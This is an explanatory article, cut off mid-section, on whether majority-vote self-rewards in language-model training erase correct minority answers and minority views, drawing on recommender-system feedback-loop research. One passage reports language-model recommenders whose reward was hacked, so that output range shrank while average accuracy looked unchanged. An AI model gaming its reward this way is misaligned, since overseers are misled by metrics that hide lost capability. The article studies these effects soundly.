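# Do frequency-based self-rewards erase long-tail knowledge and minority views?

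## How a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Frequency-based self-rewards train a language model on questions without supplied answers. The model answers each question many times, a program counts how often each answer occurs, and training makes the frequent answers more likely. This needs no answer key or human judge, and it has brought large gains in accuracy on mathematical problems. It also closely resembles what happens in recommender systems that learn from their own popularity data, where rarely chosen items can become even less visible. It is an open question whether the same happens to rare but correct facts and minority opinions, and the answer depends largely on how the reward works.

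A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together these probabilities determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer to a question. Asked when a certain bridge opened, a model might answer 1889 with probability 0.44 and 1887 with probability 0.31, with the remainder spread over other years. When the model reasons at length before answering, nobody can read these figures off directly, because a huge number of different chains of reasoning end in the same year. They can be estimated by running the model repeatedly with its random draws switched on and counting the share of runs that end in each year. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats repeated sampling as an estimate of the model's answer distribution. The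 estimate improves with the number of samples, but more samples don't make the model any more likely to answer correctly on a given run.

### From choosing an answer to training on it

At first, the count was used only to pick an answer, not to train the model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and kept the most frequent final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark rose from 56.5% for a single answer to 74.4%. The paper's hypothesis was that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree with each other. The debate over self-rewards is largely about when this holds.

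Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the vote to create training data. The researchers sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from PaLM-540B and fine-tuned the model on those that reached the most frequent answer, without checking it against a correct one. Accuracy on GSM8K, with voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Across their benchmarks, a single chain from the trained model did about as well as a vote by the original, so training had in effect taught the model to give the answer it would have reached by voting. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the most frequent answer can be wrong. They relied on their finding that, on GSM8K's training questions, answers with a larger share of the samples were correct more often, and wrong answers that won the vote tended to win narrowly.

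*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the vote at every training step, using the current model, instead of taking it once before training. The vote serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs are scored and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the unlabelled training questions are often the ones the model is tested on. For each question, TTRL draws 64 samples for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the other five models in the main comparison gained between one and five points.

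### One training step on one question

In the bridge example, suppose the right year is 1887 and the model produces 16 samples: seven end in 1889, five in 1887, two in 1878, and one each in 1901 and 1910. The leading answer, meaning the one the model gives most often, is 1889. It has only 44% of the samples, but "majority vote" is a loose name, and a plurality is enough. The year 1887 is a correct minority answer, meaning that it is right and appears among the samples but is not the leading answer.

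The majority-vote reward is 1 for each sample that matches the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Here seven samples earn 1 and nine earn 0, including the five correct ones. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) object in *CoRE* that the vote discards a correct answer whenever it is in the minority.

The usual algorithm for turning rewards into an update is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each sample against the other samples for the same question. From the sample's reward it subtracts the group's average reward, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

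$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The number $A_i$ is the sample's advantage. A positive advantage makes the sample's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the bridge example, the average reward is 7/16, or 0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.50. Each sample ending in 1889 therefore gets an advantage of +1.13, and every other sample gets −0.88.

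Two other rewards serve as comparisons. The gold reward gives 1 to samples that match a known correct answer and 0 to the rest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, define it alongside the majority-vote reward and point out that the two coincide whenever the leading answer is correct, so they differ only on questions where the vote is wrong. The agreement reward is a graded version of the vote, in which a sample earns the share of the other samples that match it. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, use a close variant that also counts the sample itself, giving 7/16 for 1889 where the definition here gives 6/15. GRPO's rescaling removes this difference. The rewards for the 16 samples above are as follows, with advantages in brackets.

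| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Agreement reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 7 | 1 (+1.13) | 0.40 (+0.91) | 0 (−0.67) |
| 1887 (correct) | 5 | 0 (−0.88) | 0.27 (0.00) | 1 (+1.48) |
| 1878 | 2 | 0 (−0.88) | 0.07 (−1.36) | 0 (−0.67) |
| 1901 and 1910 | 1 each | 0 (−0.88) | 0.00 (−1.81) | 0 (−0.67) |

The advantage for 1887 under the agreement reward is exactly zero only because of these particular counts. If 1889 still had seven samples, one more sample for 1887 would make 1887's advantage positive, and one fewer would make it negative. A strong runner-up therefore does better under the graded reward than under the vote, while an answer that appears only once does worse.

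Advantages belong to single samples, and the effect on an answer also depends on how many samples gave it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write this out for the simplified case in which every answer has its own adjustable score. One step of majority-vote training changes the score of answer $a$ in proportion to

$$\frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbf{1}\{a = L\} - f\right)$$

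where $G$ is the number of samples, $N_a$ the number that gave answer $a$, $L$ the leading answer and $f$ its share of the samples. The term $\mathbf{1}\{a = L\}$ is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for any other. With the bridge's numbers, 1889 gains 0.25, 1887 loses 0.14, 1878 loses 0.05, and 1901 and 1910 lose 0.03 each. The correct minority answer takes the largest loss, because it occurred often enough for the update to push it down five times. An answer that never came up gets no push of its own.

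In a real network, all answers to all questions depend on the same parameters instead of each having a separate score. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions. The main runs of Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per batch, with 16 samples each. How the probability of 1887 changes therefore also depends on the updates from the other 255 questions.

The next time the question comes up, the samples come from the updated model. If the update followed the formula, 1889 is now somewhat more likely to lead, and by a larger margin. Repeated often enough, this can end in lock-in, where one answer holds nearly all the probability and further training does not dislodge it. Hwang and colleagues set the threshold at 95%. When all 16 samples agree, every reward is the same, so every advantage is zero and the question no longer contributes to the update. The gold reward also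 gives no training signal when the samples are all right or all wrong. In one batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, only 164 of 256 questions had both right and wrong samples. The majority-vote reward was still active on many of the others, and it can keep reinforcing a leading answer when none of the samples is correct.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case no number of samples will help. Or the most likely answer may, by chance, fail to lead in a small draw. If the bridge model's true probabilities are 0.44 and 0.31, the less likely year will get more votes in roughly a quarter of draws of 16. The less likely year is correct here, so those draws would reward the right answer, but they would reward an error on a question where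 the model favours the right answer by the same margin.

### What the reward can and cannot add

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common tendency of these methods as sharpening, which means that training moves probability towards answers the model already favours without adding knowledge. In its analysis, the same is true of rewards based on confidence (a high probability for the model's own output) and low entropy (little spread over the possible next tokens), although neither involves counting answers. Sharpening helps where the favoured answer is usually right and does damage where it is usually wrong.

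Researchers use two measures to tell sharpening from a wider gain in ability. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ samples is right, and maj@k is the share on which the most frequent answer among the $k$ samples is right. The bridge question counts as a success for pass@16 and a failure for maj@16. If training raises maj@k but not pass@k, the model is more often giving right answers that it could already produce. If pass@k falls, correct answers have disappeared from the samples on some questions, which is the loss that matters for rare knowledge. Training with outside supervision can also raise maj@k without raising pass@k. The DeepSeek team found this on two mathematics benchmarks, using a reward model trained on judgements of correctness.

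On problems from the AMC, another American competition, Zuo and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with single-sample accuracy more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. If a self-reward only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, single-sample accuracy could at best reach that of the initial vote. Wilson and colleagues infer from such results that information must pass between questions through the shared parameters.

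### Where such rewards are in use

Votes can be counted only when answers match exactly, so most of this work uses mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) loosens this requirement for translation and summarisation by scoring each output on its average similarity in meaning to the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) surveys extensions to image reasoning and self-play, and notes that in all of these, consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. In self-play systems such as R-Zero, one model invents problems and another solves them. The solver is rewarded for matching the majority vote, and the inventor is rewarded most for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50%, so this design favours questions with close votes. Related methods tune models for factual accuracy by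 favouring claims that recur across their samples.

Leading laboratories appear to rely on other kinds of reward. A paper by He and colleagues attributes the reasoning performance of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, all leading models of 2025, to rewards that check answers against a known truth. No report found so far describes a leading laboratory training a released model with a frequency-based self-reward. This is only weak evidence that none does, since companies disclose little about their recent training. Huang and colleagues worked largely at Google and used one of its biggest models, but for a research experiment. Most experiments since then have used open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

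### Three things "rare" can mean

The worry about long-tail knowledge and minority views conflates three kinds of rarity. A subject can be rare in a model's training text, an answer can be rare among the model's samples, and a view can be rare among people. Only rarity among the samples directly affects the reward. The other two matter to the extent that they correlate with rarity among the samples, which they don't necessarily do.

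A long-tail fact is a fact about a subject that seldom appears in the training text. Few documents mention the village of Llanfihangel-y-Creuddyn, but a model asked which country it is in will very probably answer Wales nearly every time, because the name is plainly Welsh. A majority-vote reward would reinforce this correct answer. Only measurement can show how many obscure facts are like this one and how many are like the opening year of the bridge.

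The reverse case, a familiar subject with a rare right answer, is common in competition mathematics. AIME problems use school algebra and geometry, which training text covers at length. Yet when Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer on only 37% of the questions. On the rest, the correct answer was in the minority or missing from the samples because the problems were hard, not because the subject was obscure.

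A minority view is an opinion held by a smaller part of a human population, and it need not be right or wrong. Suppose three in ten people in a kingdom want a republic, but a model asked to choose between a monarchy and a republic picks the republic in 12 of 16 samples, perhaps because republicans write more. The majority-vote reward would strengthen the human minority's view and weaken the view most people hold. If the model picked the republic in only 4 samples, the reward would weaken the minority's view instead. No gold reward exists for such a question, so in either case the harm would show only in the range of opinions the model still gives, not in its accuracy.

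## What feedback loops in recommender systems did to unpopular items

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show each user, and most of them learn from records of what users chose before. Those choices depended partly on what the system showed, so a recommender learns from popularity that it helped to create. The resulting problem is usually called popularity bias, a tendency to show popular items more often than users' interest in them warrants. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, note that some researchers use the term more loosely, for any emphasis on popular items. The strict sense matters more for a feedback loop, because a system that showed items exactly in proportion to their popularity would have no built-in tendency to make the popular ones more popular.

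### How the loop works

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into three stages. Users click, watch or buy, and the system logs what they do. A model learns from the log to predict what each user will choose. The system then shows each user the items with the highest predictions, which influences what users choose next and so what gets logged. Collaborative filtering, the most widely used design in online shops, predicts a user's choices from what people with similar histories chose.

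Suppose two films would please equally many people, but by chance one has 60 views and the other 40. If a service showed each film in proportion to its past views, the split would on average stay at 60 to 40. If it showed everybody only the film with more views, the other would gain views only from people who found it on their own, and the gap would keep growing. Nobody could tell from the log that the two films were equally appealing. As Chen and colleagues point out, a missing click does not mean that a user disliked an item, because the user may never have seen it.

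### Simulating twenty rounds

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the feedback loop because they had no access to a live platform. They started with MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings, generated a list for every user, and had each simulated user pick a film from the list, with films near the top more likely to be chosen. They then estimated each user's rating of the chosen film and added it to the data for the next round.

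The experiment used three algorithms. MostPopular recommends the films with the most ratings that the user has not yet seen. UserKNN uses the ratings of the 50 most similar users. BPR learns 50 numbers for each user and each film and ranks films by how well the two sets match. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's list fell, most clearly for BPR. BPR had begun with fairly varied recommendations and also had the steepest rise in popularity. The paper plots these results as curves but does not state the size of the changes.

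A short derivation in the paper explains the rise. Let the recommended films be more popular than the films in the log by an average of $\theta$. Adding $K$ choices from the recommendations to a log of $|D|$ entries then raises the log's average popularity by

$$\frac{K\,\theta}{|D|+K}$$

and the next model starts from this higher average. In MovieLens, one new film per user is about 0.6% of the log, so a single round moves the average by only about 0.6% of $\theta$, but the steps add up. They do so only if $\theta$ is positive, which the derivation takes for granted. Whether it is positive, and how large, depends on the algorithm. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a simulation from 2015 in which some algorithms reinforced popularity bias over time while others reduced it.

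Mansoury and colleagues also studied a minority group of users, women, who made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in the women's records moved towards the original mix for the whole population, while the men's moved slightly away from it, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply. The women's records also moved further from their own starting point than the men's did. The researchers attribute this to men having supplied most of the ratings, which made the recommended films more likely to be ones that men had rated. Part of the difference in how far the records moved may arise because the women had rated fewer films on average (144, against 174 for the men), so adding the same number of films would have changed their records more in any case. The researchers stress that these were changes in the system's picture of users' tastes,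 not in the tastes themselves.

The simulated users chose films by their position in the list, regardless of whether the films appealed to them, so the recommender learned almost nothing new about taste from their choices. The simulation is therefore a better guide to a feedback loop without outside information than to a real shop or streaming service.

### Variety for one user and variety across all users

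A recommender can increase the variety of what each person consumes while making consumption across all users less diverse. Suppose four people each buy one book, all in different genres, and a recommender then persuades each of them to buy the same thriller as well. Each person now reads two genres instead of one, but a single book accounts for half of all sales. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed with a theoretical model and simulations that these two effects can occur together.

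Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested whether recommendations concentrate sales in a field experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The data cover 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that "people who purchased this item also purchased", another tenth saw a version based on views, and the rest saw no panel. Both panels made total purchases more concentrated, and the purchase-based one had the stronger effect. With it, the top-selling product subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without a panel, and the top five accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Individual users' purchases did not become clearly less varied, and film buyers' purchases became more varied, but similar users were exploring the same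 products.

Niche products sold more with the panels than without them, but lost market share because popular products gained more. The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of many rounds of feedback. The retailer retrained the algorithms every three days on data from the whole site, but 77% of the users in the experiment saw no panel, so most of the new data came from people whom the recommendations hadn't influenced. The concentration that Lee and Hosanagar measured is therefore mainly the direct effect of showing recommendations. They tested only collaborative filtering, and cite an earlier simulation in which recommenders that match products by their attributes increased overall variety.

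Newer simulations run the loop for longer. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulated two more years, retraining seven recommenders every month. They varied how often shoppers chose from the recommended list instead of unaided. Greater reliance on recommendations made each person's purchases more varied by the end, by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender, but with most recommenders it reduced variety across all shoppers, by as much as 28%.

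The gain in individual variety depended on the baseline. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a follow-up that added music listening data from Last.fm, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) compared each simulation with its own earlier state. Individual variety started higher when users relied more on recommendations, but at any fixed level of reliance it fell over time with every recommender. The effect on variety across all users still differed between recommenders and between shopping and music.

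### Better recommenders lean less on popularity

LightGCN and NeuMF differed especially widely in the 2025 simulations. When shoppers always followed LightGCN, which works on a network of users and products, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, kept overall variety about the same as without recommendations and reduced the overlap by up to a third. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, since Item-KNN, the least accurate of the personalised recommenders, also made shoppers slightly less alike. But accuracy could plausibly help, because a recommender that can infer a person's tastes from little evidence can rely less on popularity.

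The largest recent field study partly supports this. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period. The improvements shifted recommendations, and then viewing, from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but had almost no effect on the least popular ones.

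Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit whenever it has too little data to identify a better match. Improvements reduce the data it needs. Hits already reached the people who wanted them, and the most obscure titles still had too few viewers to learn from, so the titles in between gained most. This last step is an assumption of the model, so the experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

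The Netflix result is compatible with Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas the Netflix study, whose researchers all worked for the company, compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one. A recommender can concentrate consumption more than having no recommender would, but less than its predecessor did. Neither experiment followed one system through many rounds of retraining, and such evidence is scarce. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that nearly all the research consisted of computational experiments, with very few field tests. The evidence that feedback loops worsen popularity bias over time therefore comes mainly from simulations, whose outcomes depend on the algorithm and on how the simulated users choose.

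### When early luck picks the winner

None of these studies can show whether the items that won were better than the ones that lost. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) designed an experiment that could, often called Music Lab, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people listened to and rated songs by unknown bands, and could download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and the 48 songs. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality, since its members couldn't see what others had downloaded. They randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero.

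In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts. The hits also differed from world to world, although the songs were the same and the participants were similar. Both effects were larger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

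A follow-up experiment showed 12,207 participants false download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. Neither experiment used a recommendation algorithm. Visible counts were enough for early downloads to influence later ones, even though participants could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it.

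### Popularity inside attention-based models

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommenders built on the transformer, the architecture that language models also use. A transformer predicts the next item from a user's history, and its attention mechanism sets how much each past item counts. It scores each past item for relevance, applies an exponential function to the scores and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The exponential turns a small lead in score into a multiple in weight, so a lead of 1 gives about 2.7 times the weight and a lead of 2 gives about 7.4 times.

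To measure whether this favours popular items, they compare attention with frequency:

$$\text{AR}(h,h') = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M_h/M_{h'}\right]}{p_h/p_{h'}}$$

Here $p_h$ is the share of the history that consists of item $h$, and $M_h$ is the share of attention it receives. If one item appears three times as often as another and gets three times the attention, the ratio is 1. If it gets six times the attention instead, the ratio is 2. The paper derives a lower bound on this ratio that favours the more frequent item when both items are about equally relevant to the prediction. Frequent items receive more training updates early on, which raises their scores, and the exponential magnifies the difference.

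The result relies on strong simplifications. It covers a single attention component with a substitute training objective, and it assumes that later training does not fully undo the early advantage. Han and colleagues cite earlier work to support that assumption but say that a general proof is difficult. Their analysis shows that a transformer can amplify popularity in this way, but it does not measure how much deployed transformers do so.

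Han and colleagues also prove that concentration rises from round to round when a model is repeatedly retrained on a log that mixes fresh choices by users with choices copied from an earlier version of the model. They measure concentration as the probability that two random choices from the model are the same. Each new model reproduces the frequencies in its log, including the chance fluctuations that occur because the log is finite, and these copied fluctuations raise concentration. The process doesn't favour popular options, and on average every option keeps its original share.

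How far concentration rises depends on how many of the logged choices are fresh. For two options that users like equally, with 100 logged choices per round, concentration starts at 0.50. Under the assumptions of the analysis, it levels off at about 0.507 if 50 of those choices are fresh and at about 0.525 if only 10 are. With no fresh choices, a case outside the theorem, it eventually reaches 1, which means that one option gets all the logged choices even though no step was biased against the other.

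*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) reports on language models that act as recommenders, trained with a reward taken from collaborative-filtering scores, which reflect the past behaviour of many users. In one set of beauty products, the number of different items that the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. In a set of sports products, it fell from 840 to 169. Yet on the beauty products, the share of users whose actual next choice appeared in the model's top ten hardly changed, going from 8.51% to 8.43%. Among users whose next choice was a moderately popular item, however, this success rate fell by between 9% and 56% across the four settings tested. The reward came from human behaviour and not from the model's own samples, so this is not a frequency-based self-reward. The results do show that training a language model on a score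 derived from popularity can sharply reduce the range of its output without an obvious loss of average accuracy.

### Comparing the two loops piece by piece

The parts of a recommender's loop have rough counterparts in a self-rewarded language model:

| Recommender | Self-rewarded language model |
|---|---|
| An item in the catalogue | A possible answer to one question |
| The share of users who see the item | The share of samples that give the answer |
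| A click or purchase | A vote |
| Retraining on the log | An update based on the rewards |
| Users' own knowledge and tastes | No counterpart |

Items in a catalogue compete for the same few places in a list, so a famous film can crowd out an obscure one. Frequency-based self-rewards count votes separately for each question, so answers about Paris take no votes from answers about an obscure village. The counterpart of an unpopular item is therefore a correct answer that only a minority of samples give, whether or not its subject is obscure. A good recommender can also show a niche film only to the users it suits, whereas the correct answer to a factual question, such as the year of an event, is the same for everyone.

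Opinions are more like films, since people can reasonably hold different ones. The result for women in the MovieLens simulation is the nearest parallel to the loss of a minority view, but the majority there was made up of people rather than a model's own samples.

An item's exposure in a recommender system is much like an answer's share of a model's samples. Mansoury (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, defines exposure as the share of users who are recommended the item, so an item recommended to two users in 100 has an exposure of 2%. Similarly, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of sets of 16 samples. A film missing from every recommendation list can still reach viewers through search, advertising or friends, but an answer can be rewarded only when it is sampled.

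Clicks and votes are much less alike. When a user skips the first film in a list and picks the fifth, the choice gives the system information it could not have derived from its own predictions. The Music Lab participants could also listen to a song before deciding, which may be why the very best songs rarely failed. In a self-rewarded model, the samples are also the votes, so nobody judges an answer after the model produces it. In Han and colleagues' analysis, this corresponds to a zero share of fresh choices. Chance alone could then bring one answer close to certainty, and the majority-vote reward adds a systematic push towards whichever answer is leading.

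Rare answers that lose share are also worse off than niche products that do. In Lee and Hosanagar's study, niche products lost market share but sold more than before, because recommendations increased total sales. The probabilities of all the answers to a question always add up to one, so no growth in the total can make up for an answer's lost share.

A simple popularity count keeps a separate tally for each item. A language model instead shares parameters across questions, which could help it because training on one question can also correct the answer to another. But shared parameters alone do not protect unpopular items. BPR also shares parameters across users and films, and the popularity of its recommendations rose more steeply than that of the other two algorithms that Mansoury and colleagues tested.

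If the analogy holds, a majority-vote reward should narrow the range of a model's answers even where average accuracy holds steady or rises, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the damage. Fairly common correct answers should lose the most, like 1887 in the bridge example and the moderately popular products. Repeated training runs from the same starting model should sometimes settle on different answers to the same question, much as the eight music worlds ended up with different hits. This should happen mainly where two answers start out almost equally common, since a trained model already has clear preferences on many questions, while every song started from zero. Even a small share of outside information should slow the narrowing considerably.

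Recommender research cannot provide an estimate of how much truth would be lost. People who would have enjoyed a niche film are worse off when it disappears from the lists, but when a rare answer disappears from a model's samples, the model may have lost a fact or got rid of an error. Click logs contain no equivalent of this distinction. How much truth is lost depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, which only tests of language models can measure.

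## The case that majority rewards remove correct minority answers

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, a majority-vote reward tends to make the right answer rarer with each update, until it may stop appearing in the samples. Critics argue that this happens early in training and that rising average accuracy can hide it.

### Why the leading answer keeps gaining

The mathematics is simplest for the agreement reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$ to a particular question. A sample with answer $i$ matches another random sample with probability $p_i$, so $p_i$ is also its expected reward. The average reward across all samples is

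$$S = \sum_j p_j^2$$

which is the probability that two random samples agree. Before GRPO's rescaling, answer $i$ therefore has an expected advantage of $p_i - S$. Suppose that training changes each probability at a relative rate equal to the answer's advantage, so that an advantage of 0.1 means growth of 10% per unit of training time. Multiplying this relative rate by the probability itself gives

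$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S)$$

Answers with a probability above $S$ become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Since $S$ is a weighted average of the probabilities, the most likely answer is above it unless all the answers the model gives are equally likely.

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.45, the right one has 0.35, and all other answers, treated as one, have 0.20. Then $S$ is 0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.04 = 0.365.

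| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, leading | 0.45 | +0.085 | +0.038 |
| Right | 0.35 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| The rest | 0.20 | −0.165 | −0.033 |

The right answer's share shrinks from the start, even though it begins as a close second. The decline is slow at first but soon speeds up, because $S$ rises as the leading answer's share grows. Solving the equation shows that the right answer falls to 19% when the wrong one reaches 75%, and to 3% when the wrong one reaches 96%.

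Treating the remaining 0.20 as one answer affects this result. If it were spread over twenty answers with 0.01 each, $S$ would be only 0.327, and the right answer would at first grow, at a rate of +0.008, as the rare answers shrank. But this gain would be temporary, because the wrong answer would grow faster and its relative lead would widen for as long as it remained more probable than the right one.

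The assumption about relative rates is also a simplification. If training instead adjusts a separate score for each answer by ordinary gradient steps, the three rates in the table become +0.013, −0.005 and −0.008. Each rate changes in size but keeps the same sign.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation of the same form in a different setting, where GRPO learns from an imperfect checker and several good solutions compete for probability. The equation matches a model from game theory in which players gain only by making the same choice. Mehrish and Vascon analyse a related flow in which each answer also has a score for how strongly its samples support one another. With two answers, a right answer that starts with a third of the probability can win only if its support score is more than twice that of the wrong answer. A plain count of answers gives every sample equal weight, so a minority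 answer cannot win this way.

If there are enough samples for the wrong answer to win every vote, the right answer's probability in the example shrinks at a rate of 0.158 under the majority-vote reward, compared with 0.005 under the agreement reward. GRPO's rescaling narrows the difference, but the probability still shrinks almost six times as fast under the majority-vote reward.

With fewer samples, a correct minority answer sometimes wins the vote by luck, but *Co-RL* (2026) proves that it still becomes less likely on average, at least when there are only two possible answers. For any odd number of samples above one, GRPO with a majority-vote reward pushes up the probability of the more likely answer. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so any small lead tends to grow.

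### How GRPO treats lone dissenters

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters most when nearly all the samples agree, because the standard deviation is small in that case. If a share $f$ of the samples match the leading answer, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, and each of the others has $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. With 16 samples split 9 to 7, the advantages are +0.88 and −1.13. With a split of 15 to 1, they are +0.26 and −3.87, so the single minority sample gets more than three times the penalty that each of the seven gets in the 9-to-7 split. Without the division, the penalties would be 0.94 and 0.56, a ratio of less than two.

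If the lone dissenting sample is right, a gold reward would give it +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, which are the majority-vote rewards with the signs flipped. The gap between the two rewards for a single correct sample is therefore largest when correct answers are rarest. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *JURY-RL* that majority rewards under GRPO can cause output diversity to collapse as a false consensus strengthens.

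A lone dissenting answer gets a larger penalty per sample, but several dissenting answers can get a larger total penalty. Seven at −1.13 each add up to −7.9, twice the −3.9 for a lone one. GRPO also limits how far a single round of updates can move a token's probability. The scaling does strengthen the penalty each time a rare answer appears, which helps when the majority vote is right and harms when it is wrong.

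### Close races end early

The flow describes average behaviour, but a vote among 8 or 16 samples is noisy. When two answers start close together, chance can decide which one the early votes reward. Hwang and colleagues calculated the probability of each outcome, first for the simplified case in which every answer has its own adjustable score. While the gap between the two leading scores is small, random votes can widen or narrow it. Once one answer has a clear lead, the reward widens the gap faster than random votes can close it.

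They call the result a lock-in law. For small training steps, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\left(Z > \frac{\zeta}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random variable, $\zeta$ is the initial gap between the two scores, $\eta$ is the size of a training step and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one simulated example with 8 samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. According to the formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce its chance to about 15%. The last change of leader usually came long before either answer reached the 95% threshold for lock-in.

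The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Larger steps give the runner-up a better chance of overtaking the initial leader, whether or not the runner-up is correct, and smaller steps protect the leader. Tuning the step size can therefore favour correct answers only to the extent that the model's initial ranking already does.

In a real network, an update that lowers one answer's score also moves the others through the shared parameters. If one of the two leading answers is closely linked to the trailing answers, training that lowers the trailing answers lowers it too, and the second most likely answer can even become the most likely. The simple formula predicted outcomes poorly because it ignored these links. It would have matched them only if the training steps were assumed to be 12 to 40 times larger than they were. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured the links in each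 model before training and included them in the calculation.

They tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. For each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they chose 500 questions with ten options each and trained the model mostly on one question at a time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Their forecasts, made before training, predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, although the forecast probabilities were not always well calibrated.

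In other runs, the researchers trained one model on between 2 and 64 questions together. They continued some of these runs to 300 steps. In those, 1,792 questions reached lock-in, and no other answer later overtook the locked-in answer on any of them. This is strong evidence that more training with the same reward does not undo lock-in, at least over a few hundred steps.

The initially leading answer won on 68% of questions when models trained on sets of 64, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. Training on other questions can therefore help a correct minority answer as well as harm it, and the main reply to this case starts from that point. The researchers left out questions with an overwhelming favourite and balanced the rest by the size of the initial gap, so these percentages are not estimates for a typical set of questions. The models also answered with a single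 letter and no written reasoning, and training had neither GRPO's limit on large updates nor a penalty for moving away from the original model.

A smaller experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion for problems that require reasoning. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. The model's most likely response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

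### Losses behind rising accuracy

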